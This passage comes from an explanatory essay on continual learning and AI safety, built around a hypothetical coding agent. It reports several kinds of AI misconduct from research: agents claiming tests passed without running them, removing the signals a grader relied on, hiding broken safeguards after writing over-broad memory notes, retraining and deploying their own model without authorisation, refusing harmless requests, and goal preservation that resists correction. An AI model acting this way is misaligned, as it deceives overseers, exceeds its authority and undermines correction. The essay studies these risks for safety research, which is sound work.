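| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original probabilities | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
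| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supplied answers almost eliminated harmful compliance, but they made Mistral refuse two-thirds of these harmless requests. Matching the original model caused far fewer needless refusals, but Mistral still answered half of the harmful requests, as it had originally. This method therefore suits a developer who was happy with the original model. Scores on the code, summary and science tasks hardly differed, so a developer who checked only those would not have noticed the extra refusals. In a smaller trial, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless replay examples cut Mistral's needless refusals by 11 to 15 points but raised harmful compliance by one to six points.

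The table also shows that "erosion" is an incomplete description. Task training made Llama much less safe, but it also removed most of its excessive caution. Part of the change was a greater willingness to answer requests in general, which users may well have welcomed.

### Limiting weight changes and selecting samples

Another approach lets the model learn but penalises it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to the usual training error:

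*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>task</sub>(θ) + β *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>).

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, and *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart their probabilities for the next token are. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Raising β from zero to 0.5 cut the average change in behaviour from 4.7 points to 2.3. But the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones, so it also reduced improvements. When Bach and colleagues tested a similar penalty, it lowered Qwen2.5's unsafe answers only from 36.7% to 33.5% over a series of tasks. The benefit seems to depend heavily on how developers apply the penalty.

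*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a more selective limit. It estimates which directions of weight change matter most for safety and removes the part of each update that lies along them. If *g* is the new task's update and Π*g* is that part, the model receives roughly *g* − Π*g*. The method relaxes this limit in parts of the network that matter less for safety. After each task, it checks for damage to safety and trains again on safety examples if there is too much.

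When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on medicine, law and code in turn, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 85.2 with the protective method SafeAnchor. The model trained with SafeAnchor scored 61.4 on the new tasks, compared with 62.7 for ordinary fine-tuning, and each training step took about 18% more computation. That is a worthwhile trade-off if it holds for larger models. However, the safety score combines refusals, truthfulness and bias, and does not measure whether the model has begun refusing harmless requests.

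Bach and colleagues filter the training data, discarding examples with unusually high or low error and then keeping the 20% of each batch whose gradients lie closest to the median. In tests on four successive tasks, the filter reduced unsafe answers, averaged across the training stages, from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B.

Training on the same number of randomly chosen examples also helped, lowering Qwen2.5's rate to 31.1%, so a little of the benefit may come from using less data. The closest alternative, O-LoRA, which learns each task in a separate set of weight directions, reached 16.5% on Qwen2.5 and nearly matched the filter on Qwen3, at 6.8%. Average task scores rose on both Qwen models and stayed level on Llama. The filter needs no safety examples, but it increases computation by 51%. It also leaves a good deal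 of damage, since Llama still gave unsafe answers to nearly one in five harmful requests.

### Repeating character training

A developer might hope to give a model values that survive whatever it learns later. *Character training* tries to do this by teaching a model to follow a written description of its values, often called a constitution. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, devoting 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to rewarding traits such as honesty and caution. That model outperformed one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests. It also kept better alignment scores after the researchers trained it to give unsafe medical answers.

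Safety behaviour has held up less well in harsher tests. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for assigning ships fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut that to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

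A system that keeps learning could receive more character training before every release. In the closest test, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for a model without character training. By 120 steps the gap had almost closed. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts limited the figure to 65%. In a separate experiment with coding tasks that the model could cheat on, the same continued reward did not reduce cheating.

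Character training also made the model more likely to justify its harmful answers. In 92% of them, it first reasoned that its rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without character training. Monitors also caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating on coding tasks. Repeated character training may give a developer time to find a bad reward, but it is a poor substitute for correcting it.

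### From single experiments to continuous learning

Most of these experiments trained a model only once, or on three or four tasks in a row. A product that updates every five hours would pass that number on its first day. Projecting the results forward is risky because the damage varies so much with task order that there is no reason to expect a steady rate. If Llama-3-8B did keep losing safety at the average rate Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured, it would answer every harmful request after about ten tasks.

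Researchers also mostly used supervised fine-tuning on small open models, whereas Cursor uses reinforcement learning, which weakened safety behaviour much less in Elcock and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments rewarded answers that a program could check, and a model can win users' approval by the wrong means more easily than it can pass such a check. Some of the research applied no protection, while a careful company would add safety examples to the training data and test each update.

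These results are good evidence that ordinary training can unintentionally damage safety, and that the damage can accumulate over a few rounds. They don't show how a large, protected model would behave after a thousand rounds. In any case, CodeBot's developer should amend the promise that no update will refuse fewer malware requests than the original. Mistral's results show that an update could keep that promise by refusing harmless questions from security researchers, so the developer would also need to set a limit on needless refusals.

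## Is learning safer in readable memory than in the weights?

CodeBot's developer could avoid this damage by never training the model again after release and storing what it learns in a text file. The refusals in the weights would stay as they were, and anyone could open the file to see what CodeBot had learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* generally favours this approach.

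The essay compares learning systems on three features. Updates are *bounded* if something limits how far the system can move from the version its developer tested, and *unbounded* if it can drift arbitrarily far. They are *legible* if people can read what the system learned, and *inscrutable* if they can't. They can belong to one copy of the system or be *shared* among many. All three features are matters of degree. Text notes are usually legible and weight updates usually aren't, but a million notes are legible only to someone who has time to read them. A small set of added weights may be tightly bounded even though nobody can read it.

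### One wrong lesson in four designs

Suppose a programmer asks CodeBot to deal with a failing test. The code is right and the test is out of date, so CodeBot correctly updates the test. But it learns too broad a lesson, that it should change the test whenever one fails. Weeks later, another test fails because a permission check is broken. CodeBot changes the test, the build passes, and strangers can delete customers' files.

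If CodeBot keeps private text notes, an engineer can search them, find the sentence, and run the task several times with and without it. The weights are the same in every run, so a consistent difference suggests that the sentence caused it. The engineer can then delete the sentence or limit it to tests known to be out of date.

Deleting it may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop called *error reproduction*, in which a stored rule shapes what an agent does, the agent saves a record of that work, and it later derives the same rule from the record. CodeBot's store might hold a dozen sessions in which changing a test seemed to solve the problem, so the engineer would need to remove or label those too. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

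Suppose instead that CodeBot stores its memories as internal signals. The engineer may see that it saved something on a certain day, but not what. The engineer can then only remove entries one at a time and rerun the task, or clear the store and lose every lesson.

In a third design, CodeBot trains a small set of added weights for each customer. The lesson isn't stored as a separate entry that someone could delete. Switching off the whole set restores the tested model, but CodeBot also loses everything it has learned about that customer's code.

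The hardest case is a CodeBot that updates all its weights every day. If the developer has kept 120 daily snapshots, the engineer can test the middle one, rule out half of them, and repeat. About seven rounds will identify the day the behaviour appeared, but only if it appeared suddenly and stayed, since a gradual change has no single starting day. Rolling back to an earlier snapshot also discards anything useful the model has learned since, and further training to remove the fault may weaken other behaviour, including refusals.

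Text is the easiest of these to repair, but the evidence on whether it makes the mistake less likely is much less encouraging.

### How memory changes a model's behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent went through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from them, while its weights stayed fixed. With these strategies in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which those requests succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The test compared an empty memory with a full one, so the longer prompt, rather than the strategies themselves, could account for some or all of the change.

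In another experiment, the researchers gave seven models short histories of earlier cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied actions that had earned good feedback, even against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the histories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often models would accumulate such misleading experience.

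The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent remained stable until a customer gave it a high rating for an unjustified refund between rounds 50 and 60. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed. Models that trained on their own data declined gradually. A sudden change is easier to trace to one event, but it leaves less time to notice a trend. The customer-service result comes from a single scenario with ten test questions at each check, so the contrast needs more testing.

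Shao and colleagues added one instruction telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This helped, but most of the problem remained. The coding agent's refusal rate rose to 66.9%, recovering about 12 of the 45 points it had lost, and harmful choices based on the written histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what happens as memory grows. Its first experiment ran an email assistant through an Enron employee's mailbox. Violations such as leaks of private information mounted up, but they also did for an assistant with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Anyone who only counted failures over time would have wrongly attributed the increase to memory.

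The researchers therefore built up each system's memory in steps and asked the same 40 questions at every step, without letting the system save them to memory. They counted an unsafe answer as a failure only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something stored. Failures generally increased with the amount stored. On simulated medical and university office work, some designs that searched widely through old material had failure rates of 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers chose questions that had already caused problems in a pilot. A random set of questions showed the same upward trend, with lower failure rates.

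Summaries added their own risks. In one example, a system condensed two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, then told a third employee to expect £20,000, although no email had promised that amount.

Even unrelated memories can make an agent less safe. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that work directly on a user's computer, using two platforms. They gave the agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes before asking them to do common tasks. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as the notes grew, and no agent ever flagged the problem.

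The most dramatic figures on drift deserve the least weight because they all come from simulation or projection, based on 847 simulated workflows. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% in teams of agents that had drifted, and that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The paper's limitations section mentions data from financial services and 18-month observation windows, which could easily mislead readers into thinking Rath monitored real companies.

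Rath's results are also partly circular, because the stability index includes how often people have to intervene, and one reported result is that systems with low scores need more intervention. Regularly summarising an agent's history did well in the simulation, but Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in designs that often retrieved summaries. Their experiments are the better guide here. Rath's index may still be useful as a list of things to monitor, such as changes in which tools an agent uses.

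### Notes that look harmless

CodeBot's lesson about tests closely resembles a real experiment. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had models repair ten outdated tests and keep their own notes. The researchers then gave fresh sessions of the same models 50 cases in which the test was correct but a safeguard in the code was broken. They counted how often a model altered the test so that it no longer revealed the fault.

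In a separate experiment, a user told the model to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. Later sessions involved serious matters, including finance, housing and immigration, where the model should have checked with the user before acting. The table compares sessions with no memory, with the full transcript of the earlier work, and with the model's own note.

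| Model | Unsafe everyday actions: no memory | With transcript | With note | Hid broken safeguard: no memory | With transcript | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
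| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

Nobody attacked these models or gave them bad instructions. The trouble often began when a model wrote down a lesson without the circumstances in which it applied. If a lesson is right only in situation *c*<sub>0</sub>, a model that exactly follows the note "do this in *c*<sub>0</sub>" makes no mistakes. If the note is only "do this", the model is wrong in every other situation, so its error rate rises from zero to *P*(*x* ≠ *c*<sub>0</sub>), the chance that a new situation *x* differs from *c*<sub>0</sub>. If nine in ten of CodeBot's failing tests reveal real faults, leaving out the words "out of date" makes it wrong nine times in ten.

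Better wording would help less than this suggests, because models also apply narrow notes too broadly. Liang and colleagues rated 93% of the permission notes as broader than what the user had said. But the narrower notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 turned the user's request into a standing rule in only 15% of its notes, far less often than the Claude models, but its unsafe actions also rose.

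This weakens the main argument for readable memory. A reviewer may see nothing alarming in the note "this user prefers not to confirm deletions". To find out how it affects the model's behavior, someone has to test the model with the note on unrelated tasks.

Notes about feelings can also distort technical judgement. After users said they had been hurt by feedback that missed errors, Opus 4.7's notes led it to report flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. *PersistBench* (2026) tested for the opposite fault, excessive agreement with user beliefs stored in memory, and found a median failure rate of 97.8% across models.

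Fable 5's low rates suggest that better models may handle their notes more carefully, although a safety filter prevented some failures by ending 39% of its sessions in the safeguard test. Newer models don't always do better, however. On a separate coding benchmark whose tests contradicted the specification, notes raised cheating by four percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 but by 45 for the newer Opus 4.8. Liang and colleagues mostly tested one company's models in scenarios designed to expose harm, so these figures don't predict how often ordinary users will encounter the problem.

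### Keeping records instead of lessons

Transcripts usually did less damage than notes in these tests, so it may be safer to keep a record of what happened and discard the agent's conclusions. Wang and colleagues built a system that does this by retrieving similar past work for each new task and, if useful, writing guidance that it deletes afterwards. It had the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the benchmarks measured ordinary competence, not safety. An old error in the saved records can still affect later tasks. Transcripts aren't reliably safe, either. When Sonnet 4.6 processed batches of decisions that people had supposedly reviewed, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had a transcript or a note.

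Another option is to check memories as the system retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor to predict, before the model replied, whether the retrieved material would cause a violation. It caught 97% of violations in the medical test and 98% in the university test. Its other scores imply that roughly half of its alarms in the medical test and three in five in the university test were false. That may be acceptable if the system simply answers without memory after an alarm, but having a person review every alarm would be expensive.

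### Lessons shared between copies

A bad note in one programmer's file does limited harm. But if 500 copies of CodeBot read the same file, all of them may start hiding broken permission checks the next morning, and each may save new records based on the note. A correction can reach all 500 just as quickly, but it won't necessarily undo the records they have already saved.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that until recently one copy of a model could influence another only indirectly, for example by persuading a person to paste its words somewhere. Shared memory lets copies influence each other directly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because a system with that desire has a reason to pass it on. Experiments in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay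 and colleagues, 2026) showed that a harmful goal can pass through stored text to a later agent that did not start with it. Auditing the memory reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Companies can limit the spread by recording who wrote each note and which earlier notes it came from. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested this in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), using MemClaw, a commercial service from a company that employs some of them. They correctly reconstructed all 50 of the four-step chains of notes they tried. With such a record, an engineer could find the notes that other copies had derived from CodeBot's mistake.

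They also found a fault that would make a bad lesson harder to correct. MemClaw rejects new notes that closely resemble existing ones before it checks for contradictions. "Change the test when it fails" and "Don't change the test when it fails" are nearly identical as text, so the service could discard the correction as a duplicate and keep the mistake.

Text is also easy to copy. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, 80 million times the size of Claude Code's 25-kilobyte index of notes. Developers can guard the weights, but someone could email a small text file and use it with a different model. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges that an agent whose lessons and personality are all in text files could reproduce itself by copying them, without anyone stealing the weights. It still considers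 unreadable shared memory more dangerous, because people can at least search text for what has spread.

### Skills that text may not hold

Some researchers doubt that text can carry everything a system needs to learn. The essay quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who considers an AI that invents new fields and then builds further fields on them, as people have done over thousands of years. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all, but argues that if they can, they will have to update their weights. Models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training data, and centuries of new knowledge held only in the context window would be an extreme case.

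This argument is plausible for frontier research, but it doesn't show that an AI bookkeeper or programming assistant needs new weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that bounded, readable updates may be enough for most learning on the job.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a practical limit of text stores called *functional forgetting*, in which a note remains on disk but ranks too low for the system to retrieve it. A warning never to alter a correct test could stop working this way. A lesson in the weights needs no retrieval and may generalise beyond the case that produced it, but it is much harder to trace or remove. The paper therefore describes weights as best suited to stable, well-tested skills that a system uses often. A developer could keep CodeBot's new lessons in text, see which ones prove reliable, and train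 only those into the next release.

Competition may upset this arrangement. If unbounded learning makes systems much more capable, open-source developers may release them and pressure other companies to follow. According to the essay, companies may instead keep such systems for internal use and release tested snapshots.

The essay also reports its own survey of ten AI safety researchers, one of whom did not want their answers published. Every question was optional, so some results rest on only six or seven people. Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50%, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first AI able to do most paid work would be a continual learning agent. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart.

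They also disagreed about whether learning would change a system's goals. Eight of nine expected agents based on language models to reflect on their goals, for instance when an instruction to be helpful conflicts with one to avoid harm. An agent with lasting memory could save its conclusions and act on them in later sessions. Only three of seven expected this to change the goals of early, highly capable agents significantly. All who answered agreed that continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to retrain a system for harmful purposes. One respondent doubted that people could keep up with reviewing all the text such agents might produce.

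## What happens when an AI system changes itself?

When CodeBot learns by writing notes, its developer has still decided what kind of change is possible, but a system that modifies itself may decide this too. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a *self-edit* as an executable procedure by which a system intends to make its future version better at a task. In principle, this could be any program, including one that collects data and retrains the weights or one that rewrites the software around the model.

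An update rule turns the system's state *z* into its next state. If the system chooses its own changes, the rule itself depends on *z*, so a fault in the system's current judgement can shape the next version. Suppose CodeBot treats a passing test suite as proof that code is correct. If it redesigns its own review procedure, it may drop a slow check of user permissions because that check never makes a test pass. The next version is then even less likely to notice that code can pass every test and still be wrong.

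Good judgement carries forward in the same way, which makes self-modification attractive. A coding agent that becomes a better programmer may also become better at reprogramming itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems.

### Proving a change useful: the Gödel machine

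The strictest safeguard would be to allow a change only with a mathematical proof that it helps. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that follows this rule and can rewrite any part of its own code. The logician Kurt Gödel's work on self-referring formulas inspired the program and its name.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. Its designer supplies axioms, formal statements that the machine takes as true, about the hardware, the starting code and the environment. The designer also supplies a utility function, which scores how well things are going. A typical one is the total reward *r* that the machine expects from the present time *t* until the end of its life at *T*:

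*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)].

The searcher pairs each candidate rewrite with an attempted proof. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes that

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep searching).

This test is demanding because "keep searching" includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber could therefore show that each accepted change is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function. Some proofs would be easy. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove it worthwhile without calculating the exact benefit.

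Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must skip some changes that would help. It must also skip changes it cannot prove useful with the time and memory it has. The practical difficulty is worse for a language model, since nobody can write axioms that predict how programmers will respond to a change in CodeBot. Even a new tool for running tests might help one coding agent and hinder another.

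A proof also guarantees improvement only in what the utility function measures. Schmidhuber notes that if the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. If CodeBot's utility function counted only passing tests, a valid proof could justify deleting difficult tests.

### Trying changes out: the Darwin Gödel Machine

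Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with experiment. They started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. The agent's software could change, but the weights of the language model inside it could not. Each round had four steps:

1. The system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
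2. That agent read the logs of its own test attempts and proposed an improvement.
3. It wrote the improvement into its own code, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent attempted a set of programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score.

An agent could therefore stay in the archive even if it scored worse than its parent, though high scorers were more likely to produce the next version. This was useful because the best agent's ancestry included two drops in performance.

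After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves tools for replacing a few lines instead of a whole file, and had learned to try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The improved software also helped models that were not used in the search, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on SWE-bench tasks from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, which suggests that better agents were also better at modifying themselves.

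Choosing an agent by its test score can exaggerate the gain. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. On 50 tasks, the score of an agent with a true success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and picking the highest scorer from many agents favours those that scored well by luck. A developer would need to test the chosen agent on new tasks before trusting its score.

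In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent could raise its score by cheating. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had run none. The researchers asked the system to fix this and scored each agent out of 2. One agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored 2.0 by removing the signals that the scoring method relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the method could no longer detect any false reports the model made.

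A process that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen the cheat. Hiding the scoring code helped but did not prevent cheating. Cursor's Composer also found ways to avoid penalties, but it did not alter the equipment that recorded its behaviour. A system that can edit its own software may be able to disable the logs its testers depend on, so those logs need to be kept where it can't change them. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a protected component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

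The researchers ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of malicious behaviour. No person had to approve individual changes. The researchers kept the archive and the method of choosing parents outside the agents' control. Some successor systems remove such restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can itself change.

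### Models that write their own training notes

The Darwin Gödel Machine left the model's weights alone. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a model prepare material for changing them. They compare their method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. Given a short passage, the model lists facts that follow from it and then trains on the list. If θ stands for the current weights and *e* for the self-edit, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces new weights:

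θ′ = SFT(θ, *e*).

The updated model then answers questions without seeing the passage. Before the final test, the researchers had the model practise on other passages, writing several sets of notes for each. They trained it to produce more notes like the ones that led to the best answers. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, after it learned either one passage or 200 together.

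| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect. After practice, the model's own notes were about as useful as notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 for one passage, and more useful for 200 passages.

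In the puzzle experiment mentioned earlier, the model chose training settings, such as how to rotate the example grids and how quickly to learn, instead of writing notes. Its success rate was 0% without any update, 20% with settings it chose before practice, and 72.5% with settings it chose after practice. But the final test contained only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so 72.5% means 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and with settings designed by people, it solved them all. The experiment shows that a model can learn to choose useful settings, which is narrower than learning to solve puzzles in general.

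SEAL also caused forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell, though it didn't collapse. The reward depended only on the current passage, so training didn't favor notes that would protect older knowledge. The reward also wouldn't have reflected any damage to the model's refusals.

People still controlled the exam, because every passage came with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future version could write its own questions, which would let it learn from text that has none. But an error in the model's interpretation of a passage could then appear in both its notes and its exam.

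### Models that edit their weights directly

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that improved itself without any training. The model diagnosed its mistakes and changed some of the parameters responsible. Its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

This was the best of three edits from eight sessions, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In the remaining five sessions, the model withdrew its changes. The other two edits gained 4.0 points and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain could easily have been chance. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves. Every session started from the original weights, so the experiment doesn't show that one improvement can build on another. The researchers want a person to approve every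 model made this way.

*Self-WSP* (2026) tried the same idea on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, letting each edited version propose the next edit. Accuracy rose about fivefold on one maths test and more than threefold on another, but many of the edits the model kept made it worse. Random edits did equally well on the first test, though not on the second, so at least some of the gain may have come from trying many changes and measuring the results, with little help from the model's understanding of its own weights.

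Researchers can also combine the methods. *SIA-W* first improves the software around a model and then trains the model's weights on feedback from the task. On a legal classification benchmark, also training the weights raised the score by 16 percentage points over changing the software alone.

### An agent that replaced its own model

Researchers had asked all these systems to improve themselves. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that was told only to repair an application but retrained the model it ran on.

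Irregular, an AI security laboratory, ran two copies of a model with public weights. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent maintained. Both came from the same saved weights, as could easily happen at a company that runs one capable model for several purposes. The application translated plain requests into *kelp*, a query language that Irregular had invented for the experiment. At first, the application got every test query wrong.

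Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to make the system handle their queries. The request did not mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model.

The agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors, retrained it and put the new version into service. This changed both the application and the model that would power the agent's future sessions. The agent could have done this without wanting to alter itself, since retraining is a normal way to improve a model.

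The agents' environment strongly affected what they did. They were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's ordinary code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or project files suggested it. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it, but that is weak protection if models keep getting better at long technical tasks.

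The retraining had effects that a test of kelp queries would have missed. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, Irregular had planted six invented values in the training material. The new model could reproduce three of them without access to the original source: an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), an email address and a home address. If CodeBot absorbed a customer's real password this way, deleting the file that contained it would not remove it from the model.

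In another experiment, Irregular taught the model to refuse questions about fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, and it stopped refusing those questions. This is less surprising than the first result, because the request called for fewer refusals and a rule about competitors is milder than a rule against writing malware. But in both experiments the model was shared, so the changed behaviour reached every application and agent that ran on it.

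Irregular points out that training a model and deploying one can each be a legitimate engineering job, but an agent permitted to do both may combine them into a lasting change that nobody authorised. It recommends controls on whether an agent may modify the model and on how the modified model is evaluated and approved. CodeBot's developer could let it propose a retrained model but allow only a person to deploy it. The new model would go through the same controlled update process as any other release, including tests of its refusals and checks for leaked secrets.

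### The argument that agents preserve their goals

Irregular's agent replaced the model for its own future sessions during a routine repair. A well-known argument predicts that more advanced agents would be more careful about how they change. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend, among other things, to improve themselves and protect their goals unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. An agent has a reason to keep its goal, whatever that goal is, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if a later version of the agent stops wanting it.

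Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, expressed the argument mathematically and found that it depends on how an agent judges the future. Write *s*<sub>t</sub> for the state of the world at time *t*, *u*<sub>0</sub> for the agent's present goal and *u*<sub>t</sub> for the goal it will have by then. An agent could try to maximise either

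E[Σ *u*<sub>0</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)] or E[Σ *u*<sub>t</sub>(*s*<sub>t</sub>)].

Suppose CodeBot gets one point for each bug it fixes and expects to fix ten a day for 100 days. It could also rewrite its goal to award itself 1,000 points a day for doing nothing. The first kind of agent scores both options by its present goal. Fixing bugs is then worth 1,000 points and the rewrite is worth none, so it leaves its goal alone. The second kind scores each option by the goal it would have at the time, so it expects 100,000 points from the rewrite and changes its goal.

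Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. Similarly, the Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

"Harmless" has a limited meaning here, because the agent's original goal may have been bad. Goal preservation keeps a self-modifying system stable, but it could also make planned correction harder. If CodeBot's developer had accidentally taught it to value closed bug reports more than working software, goal preservation would protect that mistake and give CodeBot a reason to resist the update meant to correct it.

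Even an agent that wants to preserve its goal might have a reason to give it up. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A more intelligent AI that can read the machine's code orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The machine works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal. According to the paper, changes like this would probably be rare outside such strategic situations.

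Some philosophers question whether rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it still has. In an example from an online discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest and never finish. According to the paper, she isn't irrational if she leaves the button alone, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants the wall to be blue on the second.

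A critic replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and chooses not to press the button. This objection is convincing if the agent judges the whole future by its present goal. The paper's defender answers that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to judge the future that way, but accepts that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. The practical question is which kind of agent developers are likely to build. Another participant expects them to build agents that preserve their goals, partly because people roughly do this and current models seem to as well.

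### The argument that reflection revises values

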